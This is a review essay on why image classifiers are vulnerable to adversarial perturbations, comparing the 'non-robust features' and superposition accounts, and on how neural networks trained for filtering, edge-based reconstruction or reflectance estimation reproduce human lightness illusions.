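The online journal *Distill* published comments on this work and replies to them in August 2019. One worry was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) checked this with ten features that Goh could prove were robust. A simple classifier that used only those features, trained on the randomly relabelled images, reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs. Some of the accuracy in the middle row of the table therefore comes from robust features, and Goh considered his figure a weak lower bound. With fixed wrong labels, the same classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so he concluded that the fixed-label result was better supported.

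Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, used it to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled incorrectly. A new network trained only on these unaltered photographs, with their incorrect labels, classified 49.7% of the real test set correctly. Wallace interpreted this as *distillation*, in which a new model trained on an older model's outputs recovers what the older model learned.

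In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team largely accepted the description. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green, and a second network can learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake. The team replied that this link helps on real photographs only if it also holds in them, as they had argued about the perturbations. That seems right, but Wallace's experiment weakens one inference. Green backgrounds are visible, so success after training on wrong labels does not by itself show that the useful patterns were invisible. The fixed-label experiment is less exposed to this problem because its wrong labels depend only on the photograph's class, not on details such as its background.

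Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced adversarial examples that rarely fool other networks. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained separately on the same task, to keep giving the right answer. This should remove any pattern useful to networks in general. When he limited the change to each pixel, the standard attack fooled its target 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of the attacks *transferred*, meaning they also fooled a freshly trained network. Nakkiran's attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but transferred in only 0.8% of cases.

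He then repeated the fixed-label experiment. Networks trained on his examples scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so they had learned the visible animals under the wrong names. Even with the standard attack, his networks scored higher on the shifted labels (40.4%) than on the true ones (23.7%). When he limited the total change to the image instead, they scored higher on the true labels (33.2%) than on the shifted ones (27.3%). How much a network relies on the hidden patterns rather than the visible ones therefore depends on how the perturbation is made. Engstrom and colleagues had stressed that their models relied more on the hidden ones.

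Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in it. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule tolerates a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on 10,000 of these images until it memorised nearly all the wrong labels. A shift of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. The fragility came from fitting the decision rule to the mislabelled images.

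Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is solely responsible. They also took Nakkiran's first result as support. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on perturbed images made with a sixth network. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks on the sixth. Nakkiran's examples fit this pattern, since they hardly transfer to other networks and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the real task. Both sides agree that standard attacks at least partly exploit patterns that hold for real images, and that other attacks can succeed without doing so.

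Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether such patterns should count as features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they argued that a real feature should be useful to more than one kind of learning. They rebuilt the robust and non-robust datasets and trained encoders on them using supervised classification and three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), predicting hidden patches (masked image modelling) and removing added noise (diffusion). They then trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method trained on natural images.

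On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images reached 0.645 under supervised training but only 0.141 under diffusion training. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method.

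This result could come partly from how the non-robust images were made, since they reproduce only what a supervised classifier had picked out. To check, Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the label-free encoders, and those did not carry over either. Their disagreement with Ilyas and colleagues is partly about the word "useful", since the new experiments do not show that the patterns fail to predict labels. The finding about training methods matters more for explaining where the errors come from. The same photographs produce different weaknesses depending on what an encoder has to learn from them, so the images cannot be the whole explanation.

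Li and colleagues also retested the robust dataset with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is harder to resist than the one used in 2019. When the total change to each image was limited, supervised networks trained on such data classified up to 18.93% of attacked images correctly. When the change to each pixel was limited to 4/255, supervised training reached 3.52% and the weakest of the four training methods reached 0.23%, compared with 0.00% for a supervised network trained on the original photographs. Removing fragile patterns from the data therefore helps much less than the first experiment suggested, and a cause inside the network remains possible.

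### How overlapping features produce a false signal

Superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, is one candidate for that cause. The feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a signal along one partly registers along others. The usual model writes the layer's activity h as a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each of length 1 and multiplied by that feature's activity aᵢ. A later layer reads feature j by projecting h onto the direction of j:

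$$v_j^{\top} h = \sum_i a_i\, v_j^{\top} v_i = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^{\top} v_i.$$

A direction of length 1 has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the feature's own activity is unchanged, and the remaining sum is interference.

Suppose the target feature is inactive, and 200 other features each overlap with it by 0.05. An attacker raises the activity of each of the 200 by 0.1. Each adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the later layer's reading of the target feature, but together they add 200 × 0.005 = 1.0. The later layer then responds as if the target feature were at full strength, even though it is not in the image.

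On ordinary images this rarely happens, because few features are active at once and some overlaps are positive while others are negative. Even with all 200 features active at 0.1, overlaps with random signs would typically leave a total of about 0.07. A network can learn a threshold that cancels errors of that size, but the threshold will not stop the signal of 1.0 that an attacker produces by choosing the direction of every change so that the contributions add up.

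How much interference helps the attacker depends on how the change is limited. If no feature's activity may change by more than 0.1, changing the target directly yields 0.1 and interference yields ten times as much. If the limit is on the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), the 200 small changes have a combined size of about 1.41, which is more than the 1.0 needed to activate the target directly. Interference still matters in that case because it changes the label even though the target feature is absent.

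### Superposition in toy networks and ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account by changing the amount of superposition and measuring robustness, then changing robustness and measuring superposition. They extended a toy model from Elhage and colleagues (2022), which compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. The model stores few features when all of them are always active, because overlapping features would constantly interfere with each other, but it can store many in the same units when they are rarely active.

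Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions of the model, with features present between 10% and 100% of the time. They attacked each version with changes 10% as large as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, except for a dip where the model stored features in opposite pairs. But changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make models with more superposition look more robust, so the true relationship may be stronger than the measured one.

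To test the other direction, Gorton and Lewis trained the models on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps between features matters as well as the amount.

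A real network has no list of true features, so researchers cannot count how many it has packed into a layer. Gorton and Lewis used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. If a layer holds more features and they overlap more, a few entries should rebuild its activity less accurately. They applied this method to ResNet18 models that another team had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with several strengths of adversarial training. For any given number of dictionary entries, the autoencoder rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

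Gorton and Lewis write that they can think of no other explanation for the lower reconstruction error, but robust networks may simply represent less, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Activity that varies in fewer ways is easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap.

In the same dictionaries, a clean image activated about 126 entries on average in the last block of ResNet18, while an image altered by a strong iterative attack activated about 351. In the previous block, the average rose from 73 to 101. These increases are consistent with attacks working through interference, which should activate many features at once. But they are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that any unusual input needs more entries because the dictionaries were fitted to ordinary activity.

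Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and test whether this affected its robustness. In ResNet18, they showed only that adversarial training lowers a proxy for superposition, so the causal claim for real networks rests on the toy model.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to the missing experiment by controlling how many dimensions the final features have. They began with a synthetic task in which each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear encoder Wₑ compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and a linear readout then scores each class. The correct answer can be recomputed after an attack,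 so the researchers didn't have to assume that a small change to the input hadn't changed it.

Let w_s and w_t be the readout directions of the true class s and the attacker's target t. A change δ to the input alters the gap between their scores by

$$(w_t - w_s)^{\top} W_e\, \delta.$$

For a δ of limited length, this is largest when δ points the same way as the vector that multiplies it. The best attack is therefore

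$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s),$$

which is the paper's Proposition 1. It implies that the attack will also change the evidence for classes other than s and t if their directions overlap with the difference between those two.

Four classes, A to D, stored in two dimensions are enough to show this. The first hidden number is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and the second is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. The readout picks A if the first number is larger and B if the second is larger (negative values would indicate C or D). Under the formula, turning A into B means lowering the evidence for A and D and raising the evidence for B and C, all by equal amounts.

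| | A | B | C | D | A − C | B − D | Network's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A | A |
| After | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.68 | B | A |

Class A still has the most evidence after the attack, but the network answers B. The changes to C and D caused the error, even though they don't affect the true answer. With four hidden dimensions, the network could have represented the classes separately. It would then have compared 0.76 with 0.74 and answered correctly.

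The researchers then ran a standard attack that follows the gradient of the loss without using the formula. They compared its results with the predicted direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This close match is unsurprising, because Proposition 1 holds for any linear encoder, with or without overlapping features, and an attack that follows the gradient should find the direction that the gradient gives.

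Better evidence comes from removing the superposition. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. When the researchers held the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robustness fell steadily. These experiments provide, in the synthetic task, the intervention that Gorton and Lewis lacked in ResNet18, and its effect is in the predicted direction.

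They also used the task to explain transfer. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the features overlap in the same way and the same attack works best on both networks. How similar two networks become depends on the data. With 7 classes in 2 dimensions and independent evidence for each class, every training run arranged the features differently, and on average 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the runs produced nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred. If the training method affects the arrangement more than the network design does, this could also explain why Li and colleagues found transfer between designs but not between training methods. This explanation is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not measure the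 arrangements.

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, on four collections of photographs. They placed a narrow layer just before the final classification step. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed the network towards each class, and compared this with what they would expect from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the true class and the attacker's target because any successful attack affects both.

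| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy on clean images, CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

An attack on a truck, for instance, raised the scores for "car" and "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation is highest in the most compressed network, which has only two dimensions for ten classes and misclassifies four in ten clean images. With two dimensions, an attack can also move the features in only a few ways, so some agreement with the prediction is almost unavoidable. Differences in accuracy are less likely to explain the CIFAR-100 results, because accuracy there varied only between about 66% and 70% while the correlation fell by nearly half.

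With one dimension per class (right-hand column), the toy network had no adversarial examples, but attacks on the vision transformers still succeeded, even though their final layer had enough dimensions for every class. The transformers' class directions overlapped somewhat, and their earlier layers may also have superposition, which this experiment did not measure.

A network can also crowd its features without an imposed bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions and increased the weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that the features effectively occupied fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So an ordinary training setting can produce the same pattern. This result also gives some support to the doubt about Gorton and Lewis's measure, since activity that varied in fewer ways went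 with more interference, not less.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Their synthetic task supports the claim of sufficiency well. Nakkiran's black and white images are a good reason not to claim necessity, since a network with only two easily separated classes has no obvious need for superposition.

### Fragile patterns, interference and learned expectations

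Discussions of adversarial examples often merge two claims that can be true separately. One is that the images contain fragile patterns that predict the label, and the other is that the network stores its features in superposition, so that they interfere. The cat-and-dog classifier above is fragile without superposition. It receives both measurements separately and accurately, but the more predictive one varies on a tiny scale. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, the fragility comes from compression. The data contain no fragile patterns, since each class wins by having the most evidence.

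In real photographs the two could easily occur together, which would make them hard to tell apart. Gorton and Lewis propose that networks learned something true from the mislabelled images of 2019 because the perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful features. That could explain the result without a separate class of invisible patterns, but they offer it as theory and did not rerun the experiment.

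The distinction affects how to classify the error. An attack through interference clearly produces an extraction error, because the readout detects a feature that the image does not contain. An attack on a fragile pattern is less clear, because the attacker added the pattern to the image and the encoder detects it correctly. The answer is wrong because the network gives that pattern more weight than the visible dog. If the dog is still present in the features, the mistake partly resembles a utilisation error.

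In the Bayesian scheme, the network's reliance on fragile patterns belongs to the likelihood, because the network has learned which patterns go with which class. The prior over labels is even, since CIFAR-10 contains equal numbers of all ten classes. The reliance does count as a prior in the looser sense of any expectation learned from past images. Even then, the network is not filling in missing information, because the input contains evidence for the dog label.

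Ilyas and colleagues use the word "prior" in almost the opposite way. They analysed a simple case with two bell-shaped clouds of data and found that adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to directions in which the data vary very little, even when those directions predict the label. They describe this as enforcing a prior on the features. On their account, people already prefer patterns that survive small changes when they look at an image, and the error would arise because ordinary training does not supply this prior.

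Interference happens inside the encoder, but it also depends on expectations learned from the training data. Storing features in overlapping directions works only when those features are rarely active together, and the training data determine which features meet that condition. In the vision transformers, the class directions for cats and dogs ended up close together in run after run. An attack succeeds by producing a combination of features that almost never occurred in the training images. The experiments therefore give good evidence that adversarial errors can begin in feature extraction, but the features at fault also reflect the expectations learned in training.

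### Whether the same changes sway people

Adversarial examples are supposed to differ from illusions in that they don't shift human judgement. If people turned out to be slightly susceptible to the perturbations that fool models, the two phenomena would be more similar than their definitions suggest.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label much more often than chance. People can evidently find something in these images that relates to the computer's answer.

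However, participants were guessing how a computer had labeled the images, and they could do that without being fooled themselves. Someone might notice a texture faintly like fur, conclude that the computer had chosen "dog" and still see no dog. A test of susceptibility would ask people what they themselves see, and compare each perturbed image with a control image changed by the same amount but without the attack. Above-chance guessing also doesn't show how visible the changes were, and the more visible they were, the less relevant the result is to the imperceptible changes that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

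The same paper suggests possible reasons why people do not use the fragile patterns, such as eyesight that is not sharp enough or an inability to take in fine detail spread across a whole image. The work on transfer suggests another. If attacks carry over poorly between networks that learned the same photographs by different methods, they should carry over even less to human vision, which develops under different conditions.

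## Lightness illusions in networks trained on different tasks and inputs

In simultaneous contrast, two grey squares have the same luminance, but the one on the dark background looks lighter. Vision scientists have three main explanations. Early filters may record how a region differs from its surroundings rather than how much light it sends. The visual system may record mainly edges and then fill in the surfaces between them. Or it may infer which combination of surface and lighting most probably produced the image. Filtering would make the illusion an extraction error, because the features would already misrepresent the luminance. Filling-in would make it a completion error, as would inference about lighting, because luminance alone does not determine a surface's reflectance.

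Filter models usually predict *brightness*, the luminance a surface appears to have, and inference models predict *lightness*, the reflectance it appears to have. A white shirt in shadow, for example, can look both white (high lightness) and dim (low brightness). Researchers still test both kinds of model on many of the same figures.

Simultaneous contrast shifts a patch's appearance away from its surroundings, while *assimilation* shifts it towards them. The standard example of assimilation is White's illusion, in which grey bars replace short stretches of black and white stripes. A bar on a black stripe looks lighter than an identical bar on a white stripe, even though its long sides border white. Explanations based only on contrast between a patch and its immediate neighbours tend to predict the opposite.

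### Filters that subtract the surroundings

Zeman, Brooks and Ghebreab (2015), in *An exponential filter model predicts lightness illusions*, tested a very simple kind of filter. It computes a weighted average of the image around each point and subtracts that average from the original. The weight at distance x from the point is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{K_1}\, e^{-K_2 |x|^m},$$

where m sets the filter's shape, K₂ sets its size, and K₁ scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

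Suppose a mid-grey patch (0.5) has only black (0) and white (1) around it. Let p, b and w be the shares of the filter's weight that fall on the patch, on black and on white. The average is 0.5p + w, and since the three shares add up to 1, the filter's output is

$$0.5 - (0.5p + w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(b - w).$$

If half the weight falls on the patch, the output is +0.25 on a black background and −0.25 on a white one, matching the direction of the human illusion. For a bar on a black stripe in White's illusion, the output is positive only if the filter covers more black than white around the bar, so the filter's size relative to the stripes matters.

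Zeman and colleagues tested filters of ten sizes and ten shapes on a standard set of 28 figures, 27 of which produce an illusion in people. The best single filter predicted the direction of 21 illusions, and the best pair predicted 23. Adding more filters raised this to 24 at most. ODOG, a well-known earlier model, uses oriented filters that imitate cells in the visual cortex. Its original version had predicted 13 of the same illusions, and its best version 24. Zeman and colleagues concluded that a model does not need orientation-selective filters to account for these illusions.

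The score of 24 is less impressive than it looks because it counts only directions, and a model that guessed would get about half of them right. The researchers also used the same figures to pick the best filters and to report their scores. *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences* found a few groups of illusions that vary together across people. Three established filter models favoured contrast illusions, and none could predict how strong each illusion would be.

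Lerer, Supèr and Keil (2021), in *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle*, added steps that adapt to the image. Their model begins with two sets of oriented filters. One responds only to contrast at fine detail, while the other is coarser and also responds slightly to luminance. The model then maps the contours and learns a filter from that map, which weakens repetitive contours and strengthens unusual ones. It uses the result to adjust the original responses, then searches for the image that best fits the adjusted responses. With one set of parameters, the model predicted contrast, assimilation and "reverse contrast" illusions, including some that Lerer and colleagues say no earlier model had predicted.

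Lerer and colleagues also listed where rival models fail. In their re-implementation, ODOG failed on the Chevreul illusion, in which uniform bands look graded, and on the Benary cross, in which equal grey triangles look different depending on whether they seem to belong to a black cross or to its background. Barkan's model handled difficult variants of White's illusion but failed on simultaneous contrast. However, Lerer and colleagues describe the last step of their own model as resembling filling-in, so its success can't be credited to filtering alone.

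Evidence about where simultaneous contrast begins in people is mixed. Lerer and colleagues write that brain activity related to brightness contrast may not occur before the visual cortex. Researchers at MIT, including Pawan Sinha, instead concluded that the brightness estimate forms before signals reach the cortex, possibly in the retina. They also found that blind children in India saw the illusion almost immediately after surgery gave them sight. People therefore probably don't need years of visual experience to see the illusion, but evolution could still have built a prior into the early circuits.

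### Illusions in networks that restore images

Networks can develop similar filters without anyone designing them. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks to recover clean photographs from copies with added noise, blur or both. They then gave the networks five clean greyscale illusion figures, including White's and Chevreul's, and checked whether the greys in the output shifted in the direction that people report. They also tested a 17-layer denoiser that another team had built for practical use.

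| Task | Two hidden layers | Four hidden layers | 17 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5, both very small |
| Deblurring | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | not tested |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested |

A denoiser given a clean figure should return it unchanged, so any shift in the greys is a denoising error. A better denoiser should therefore produce weaker illusions, and the 17-layer network did leave the images almost unchanged. Depth may not be the only reason, since that network came from a different team and had a different design and training. Even the four-layer networks were wider as well as deeper than the two-layer ones, with 24 feature maps per layer instead of eight.

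The later version of this work, *Color illusions also deceive CNNs for low-level vision tasks (2020)*, explains why the networks' errors resemble people's. Linear approximations of the simple networks revealed centre-surround filters, which compare a spot with the area around it. Training on natural photographs had produced roughly the filters that vision scientists had been designing by hand. This supports filtering as a mechanism, but it also makes extraction harder to distinguish from expectation. A denoiser's filters separate noise from content according to what the training photographs looked like, so the filters contain a prior.

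Reading a percept from the output image assumes that an output grey corresponds to how light the patch "looks" to the network. Gomez-Villa and colleagues avoided this assumption in a second experiment by copying a matching task from human colour research. They changed the colour of a patch on a neutral background until the network responded to it as it had to the test patch on a coloured background. The experiment only requires the two responses to be equal, so no one has to interpret them. By this measure, the networks' illusions could differ considerably from people's, although the shallow networks had shifted in the human direction on coloured versions of White's illusion and other figures.

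### Rebuilding surfaces from edges

The filling-in account is easiest to see in the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusion. Suppose the luminance is 0.5 on both sides, rises gradually to 0.6 at the border, drops sharply to 0.4 and then returns gradually to 0.5. An edge code that records only sharp jumps will contain just the drop of 0.2. Filling in from that drop produces two uniform regions that differ by 0.2, although most of the area on both sides has the same luminance in the image.

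Explaining simultaneous contrast takes one more step. One example has a black square and a white square on a mid-grey page, each with a mid-grey patch in the middle. From the page to the patch, luminance falls by 0.5 and then rises by 0.5 through the black square, and rises and then falls by the same amount through the white one. The changes sum to zero in both cases, so a complete and accurate record of the edges gives equal patches and no illusion.

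The illusion appears if some edges count less than others. In the model from *A cortical edge-integration model of object-based lightness computation*, an edge's influence on a point declines with distance. If the outer edge counts half as much as the inner one, the sums become −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25 for the patch on black and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for the patch on white. The subtracting filter above gave the same values, so simultaneous contrast is a poor test of whether filtering or filling-in is responsible.

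Lerer and colleagues review some standard objections to filling-in. One concerns grating induction, in which a uniform grey strip across a striped pattern looks striped. If light and dark signals spread from the edges of the strip, they should average out to a uniform grey. People also see the effect at once, which seems too fast for signals that have to spread. Lerer and colleagues reply that extra boundaries could form across the strip, and that spreading could start from a coarse version of the image and so have little distance to cover. These replies keep filling-in possible, but the researchers acknowledge that they also make it harder to distinguish from filtering at several scales.

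In *Evaluating the Role of Edge-to-Surface Reconstruction as a Unifying Explanation*, Saha and Alvarez (2024) tested filling-in by training a U-Net to produce a filled-in image from an input that contained only edges. They also had 59 people match the brightness of discs that appeared in dark or light haze. Researchers had often explained this illusion by inference, because viewers seem to separate the disc from the haze in front of it. The network's errors in rebuilding the discs were consistent with the human illusion.

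Saha and Alvarez then applied the network to other figures, including the snake illusion, Koffka figures, a three-dimensional version of the Cornsweet illusion and the Kanizsa square, which also involves illusory contours. The illusions appeared when the input contained edge information and the polarity of the edge was the same all the way around the surface, for example with the surface always on the lighter side. White's illusion, which they do not list, should be a hard case by this criterion because each grey bar is lighter than its surroundings at some edges and darker at others. A bar on a black stripe borders white along its sides and black at its ends, and a bar on a white stripe has the reverse.

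In *Edge-based natural image reconstruction provides a unified account of many lightness illusions*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) trained autoencoders to rebuild natural images from edges alone. They report that the autoencoders produced a wide range of lightness illusions, including some that researchers had thought required inference about light sources and three-dimensional shape. They suggest that perceived surface lightness may come from a much more primitive computation than such inference.

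Such a network must fill in surface greys, because its input contains edges but no surfaces. The result is good evidence that these illusions can arise without anyone programming in a separate representation of lighting, but weaker evidence that lighting plays no part. Natural photographs contain shadows and haze, and a network that learns to rebuild them may learn which edges usually go with a shadow and what greys lie on either side. That knowledge would be a prior about lighting, even if no part of the network represents lighting separately.

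The experiment also doesn't show how much the edge-only input contributes to the illusions. Neither abstract describes a network of the same design trained on full luminance. If such a network showed the same illusions, the lack of surface information in the input could not be their main cause.

### Learning to separate surfaces from lighting

Corney and Lotto, whose explanation of simultaneous contrast relies on past experience, trained 50 small networks in an artificial world where they controlled that experience. Each scene was a 20 by 20 grid of matte surfaces made from overlapping discs of random greys. They multiplied the reflectances by a smoother pattern of illumination, gave the networks only the product, and trained them to estimate the reflectance of the central surface. In a fifth of the scenes, a second layer of surfaces with gaps in it lay in front, under its own lighting, like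 branches in front of a view.

Corney and Lotto then gave the networks a target with a luminance of 0.5 on uniform backgrounds. On average, the networks overestimated its reflectance by 0.36 on the darkest backgrounds and underestimated it by 0.17 on the lightest. Dark backgrounds also produce most of the illusion in people. The networks' estimates also changed with the arrangement of the background, even when its average luminance stayed the same. They estimated a reflectance of 0.32 when light rings were nearest the target and 0.74 when dark rings were nearest.

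White's illusion appeared only when the training scenes included the extra layer in front. Networks trained on flat scenes still showed contrast but not assimilation. Because the scenes were what changed, this result links a particular illusion to particular training experience more directly than any other lightness experiment described here.

Murray used the same general idea but wrote the expectations down himself. Murray (2020), in *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions*, divided an image into a 16-by-16 grid and looked for the most probable pair of maps, one for lighting and one for reflectance, that together would produce it. The model assigns a cost ε to each small patch C of the maps and gives a complete interpretation X the probability

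$$P(X) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_i \varepsilon_i(C_i)\Big),$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Interpretations with a high total cost are therefore improbable. The costs express assumptions such as these: reflectance mostly lies between 3% and 90%, low light levels are more common than high ones, edges between surfaces are more common than edges of shadows, and shadow edges tend to be straighter. Neighbouring patches exchange information until the model settles on an interpretation of the whole image.

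To get human data for comparison, Murray showed 20 people printed versions of well-known illusions on the same coarse grid. One was the Koffka ring, a grey ring that lies across the border between a light and a dark background. Observers saw no reliable difference between the two halves when the ring was whole, but they did when it was broken. They disagreed about a version of the argyle illusion, a diamond pattern with bands that seem to lie in different light. Some told Murray afterwards that they saw a strong illusion in the expected direction, and others in the opposite direction. Murray suggests the direction may depend on which part of the figure a person takes to be in brighter light.

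Murray's model reproduces simultaneous contrast, partial correction for lighting and several strong illusions that earlier models could not. But Murray based some of its assumptions on earlier lightness research, so its agreement with human perception is not a fully independent test. Training a network on rendered scenes avoids choosing the assumptions by hand, although someone still has to choose the scenes.

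In *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy*, Murray and his collaborators at York University in Toronto trained a network to estimate the reflectance at every pixel of computer-rendered pictures of geometric objects. The network reproduced the direction of most of the illusions that people saw, including the argyle, Koffka, snake and simultaneous contrast figures, and tracked human lightness matches better than three classic models. It failed on White's illusion and on a checkerboard figure that also produces assimilation.

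The York network did not show White's illusion even though its training scenes were three-dimensional, which suggests that depth alone does not produce the illusion. Corney and Lotto's extra layer put surfaces with gaps in front of other surfaces under different light. This arrangement resembles the stripes in White's illusion, which may be why their network showed it.

The results also vary between networks. In *Lightness Illusions Through AI Eyes*, Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2024) trained several designs on reflectance and found that most showed neither assimilation nor the argyle illusion. In *Comparing Deep Neural Network Architectures as Models of Human Lightness*, Patel, Murray and colleagues (2025) got human-like responses to all six of their figures, including White's. But for the argyle and assimilation figures, the effects were at least as strong in the matched controls, so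 it is unclear whether the networks responded to the elements that cause these illusions in people. In *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception*, Murray, Brainard and colleagues found that an earlier network performed well on images like its training set but poorly on unfamiliar ones, and that it failed to show several illusions.

### How people and reflectance networks differ

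A network can make the same errors as people while relying on different evidence. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, checked this by removing cues from rendered scenes. Nine people adjusted the reflectance of a patch in one part of a scene until it matched a reference patch under different light. The analysis excluded two of them. The researchers measured how far each person corrected for the lighting with

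$$\tau = \frac{\log r_m - \log r_0}{\log r_1 - \log r_0},$$

where r₁ is the reference patch's true reflectance, r₀ is the setting that would only equate the luminances, and r_m is the setting that the person chose. A τ of 1 means full correction and 0 means none.

People averaged a τ of 0.32 in the normal scenes. For example, if the reference patch reflects 40% of the light and the adjustable patch receives twice as much light, a fully correct match would be 40% and a luminance match would be 20%. A person with the average τ would choose about 25%. The network corrected more than people did. Flachot and colleagues note that their simple matte scenes on a flat screen may have contributed to the weak human result.

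The researchers then made local contrast useless as a cue by giving both patches surroundings with the same average luminance. This affected people more than removing any other single type of cue. Removing shading and shadows made little difference to people, but the network relied mostly on those cues. In a follow-up test, Flachot and colleagues found that a network could also learn to infer the lighting from faint rendering noise in the images, which people did not use.

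Training a network to estimate reflectance can produce human-like illusions, but this does not show that people's illusions arise in the same way. Human reliance on local contrast fits filtering or edge-based filling-in better than it fits the network's strategy. In related work on gloss, *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026) found that very small networks could reproduce people's judgements of glossiness, including their systematic errors, but that estimating the true physical reflectance required deep networks.

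Some human judgements do depend on assumptions about light. *Understanding the image cues driving the switch from brightness to lightness responses (2026)* examined a figure by Adelson that looks like a wall of shaded blocks. People were most likely to judge the surface rather than the raw luminance when the image was upright and the light seemed to come from the top left. A circular filter cannot explain why upright images had this effect, because turning an image upside down only turns the filter's output upside down.

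The accounts can also be combined. Rudd (2025), in *Explaining Top-down Influences on Lightness Judgments with a Computational Neural Model*, kept the idea that lightness comes from adding up measured edges, but let the weight of each edge depend on the observer's prior assumptions about the illumination.

### Comparisons that would separate the accounts

The networks above differ in their inputs, training images, size and required outputs, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The clearest comparison comes from a York University team, which trained the same system on a different task, cleaning up blurry or distorted images. The university's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision* reports that the illusion effect disappeared. If the effect came simply from how the network combined neighbouring pixels, it should have survived the change of task.

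This seems to conflict with the illusions that Gomez-Villa and colleagues found in small restoration networks. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. A lightly damaged photograph nearly determines the clean one, so a capable network can learn to return the correct greys. But even a capable network must guess at reflectance, because luminance does not determine it. This explanation fits the 2025 comparison, in which Patel and colleagues found that small and large networks trained on reflectance showed the illusions about equally well, although the large ones estimated reflectance more accurately.

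The same study came closest to separating the role of the features from that of the decoder. The researchers took encoders that had learned to classify photographs or estimate depth, froze them, and trained only the decoder to estimate reflectance. The illusions appeared both with these frozen encoders and with encoders that were trained further, so they can occur without the encoder learning reflectance. But every decoder did learn reflectance, so the experiment cannot show whether the illusions were already in the frozen features. Training a decoder to reproduce the original luminance from the same features would help answer that.

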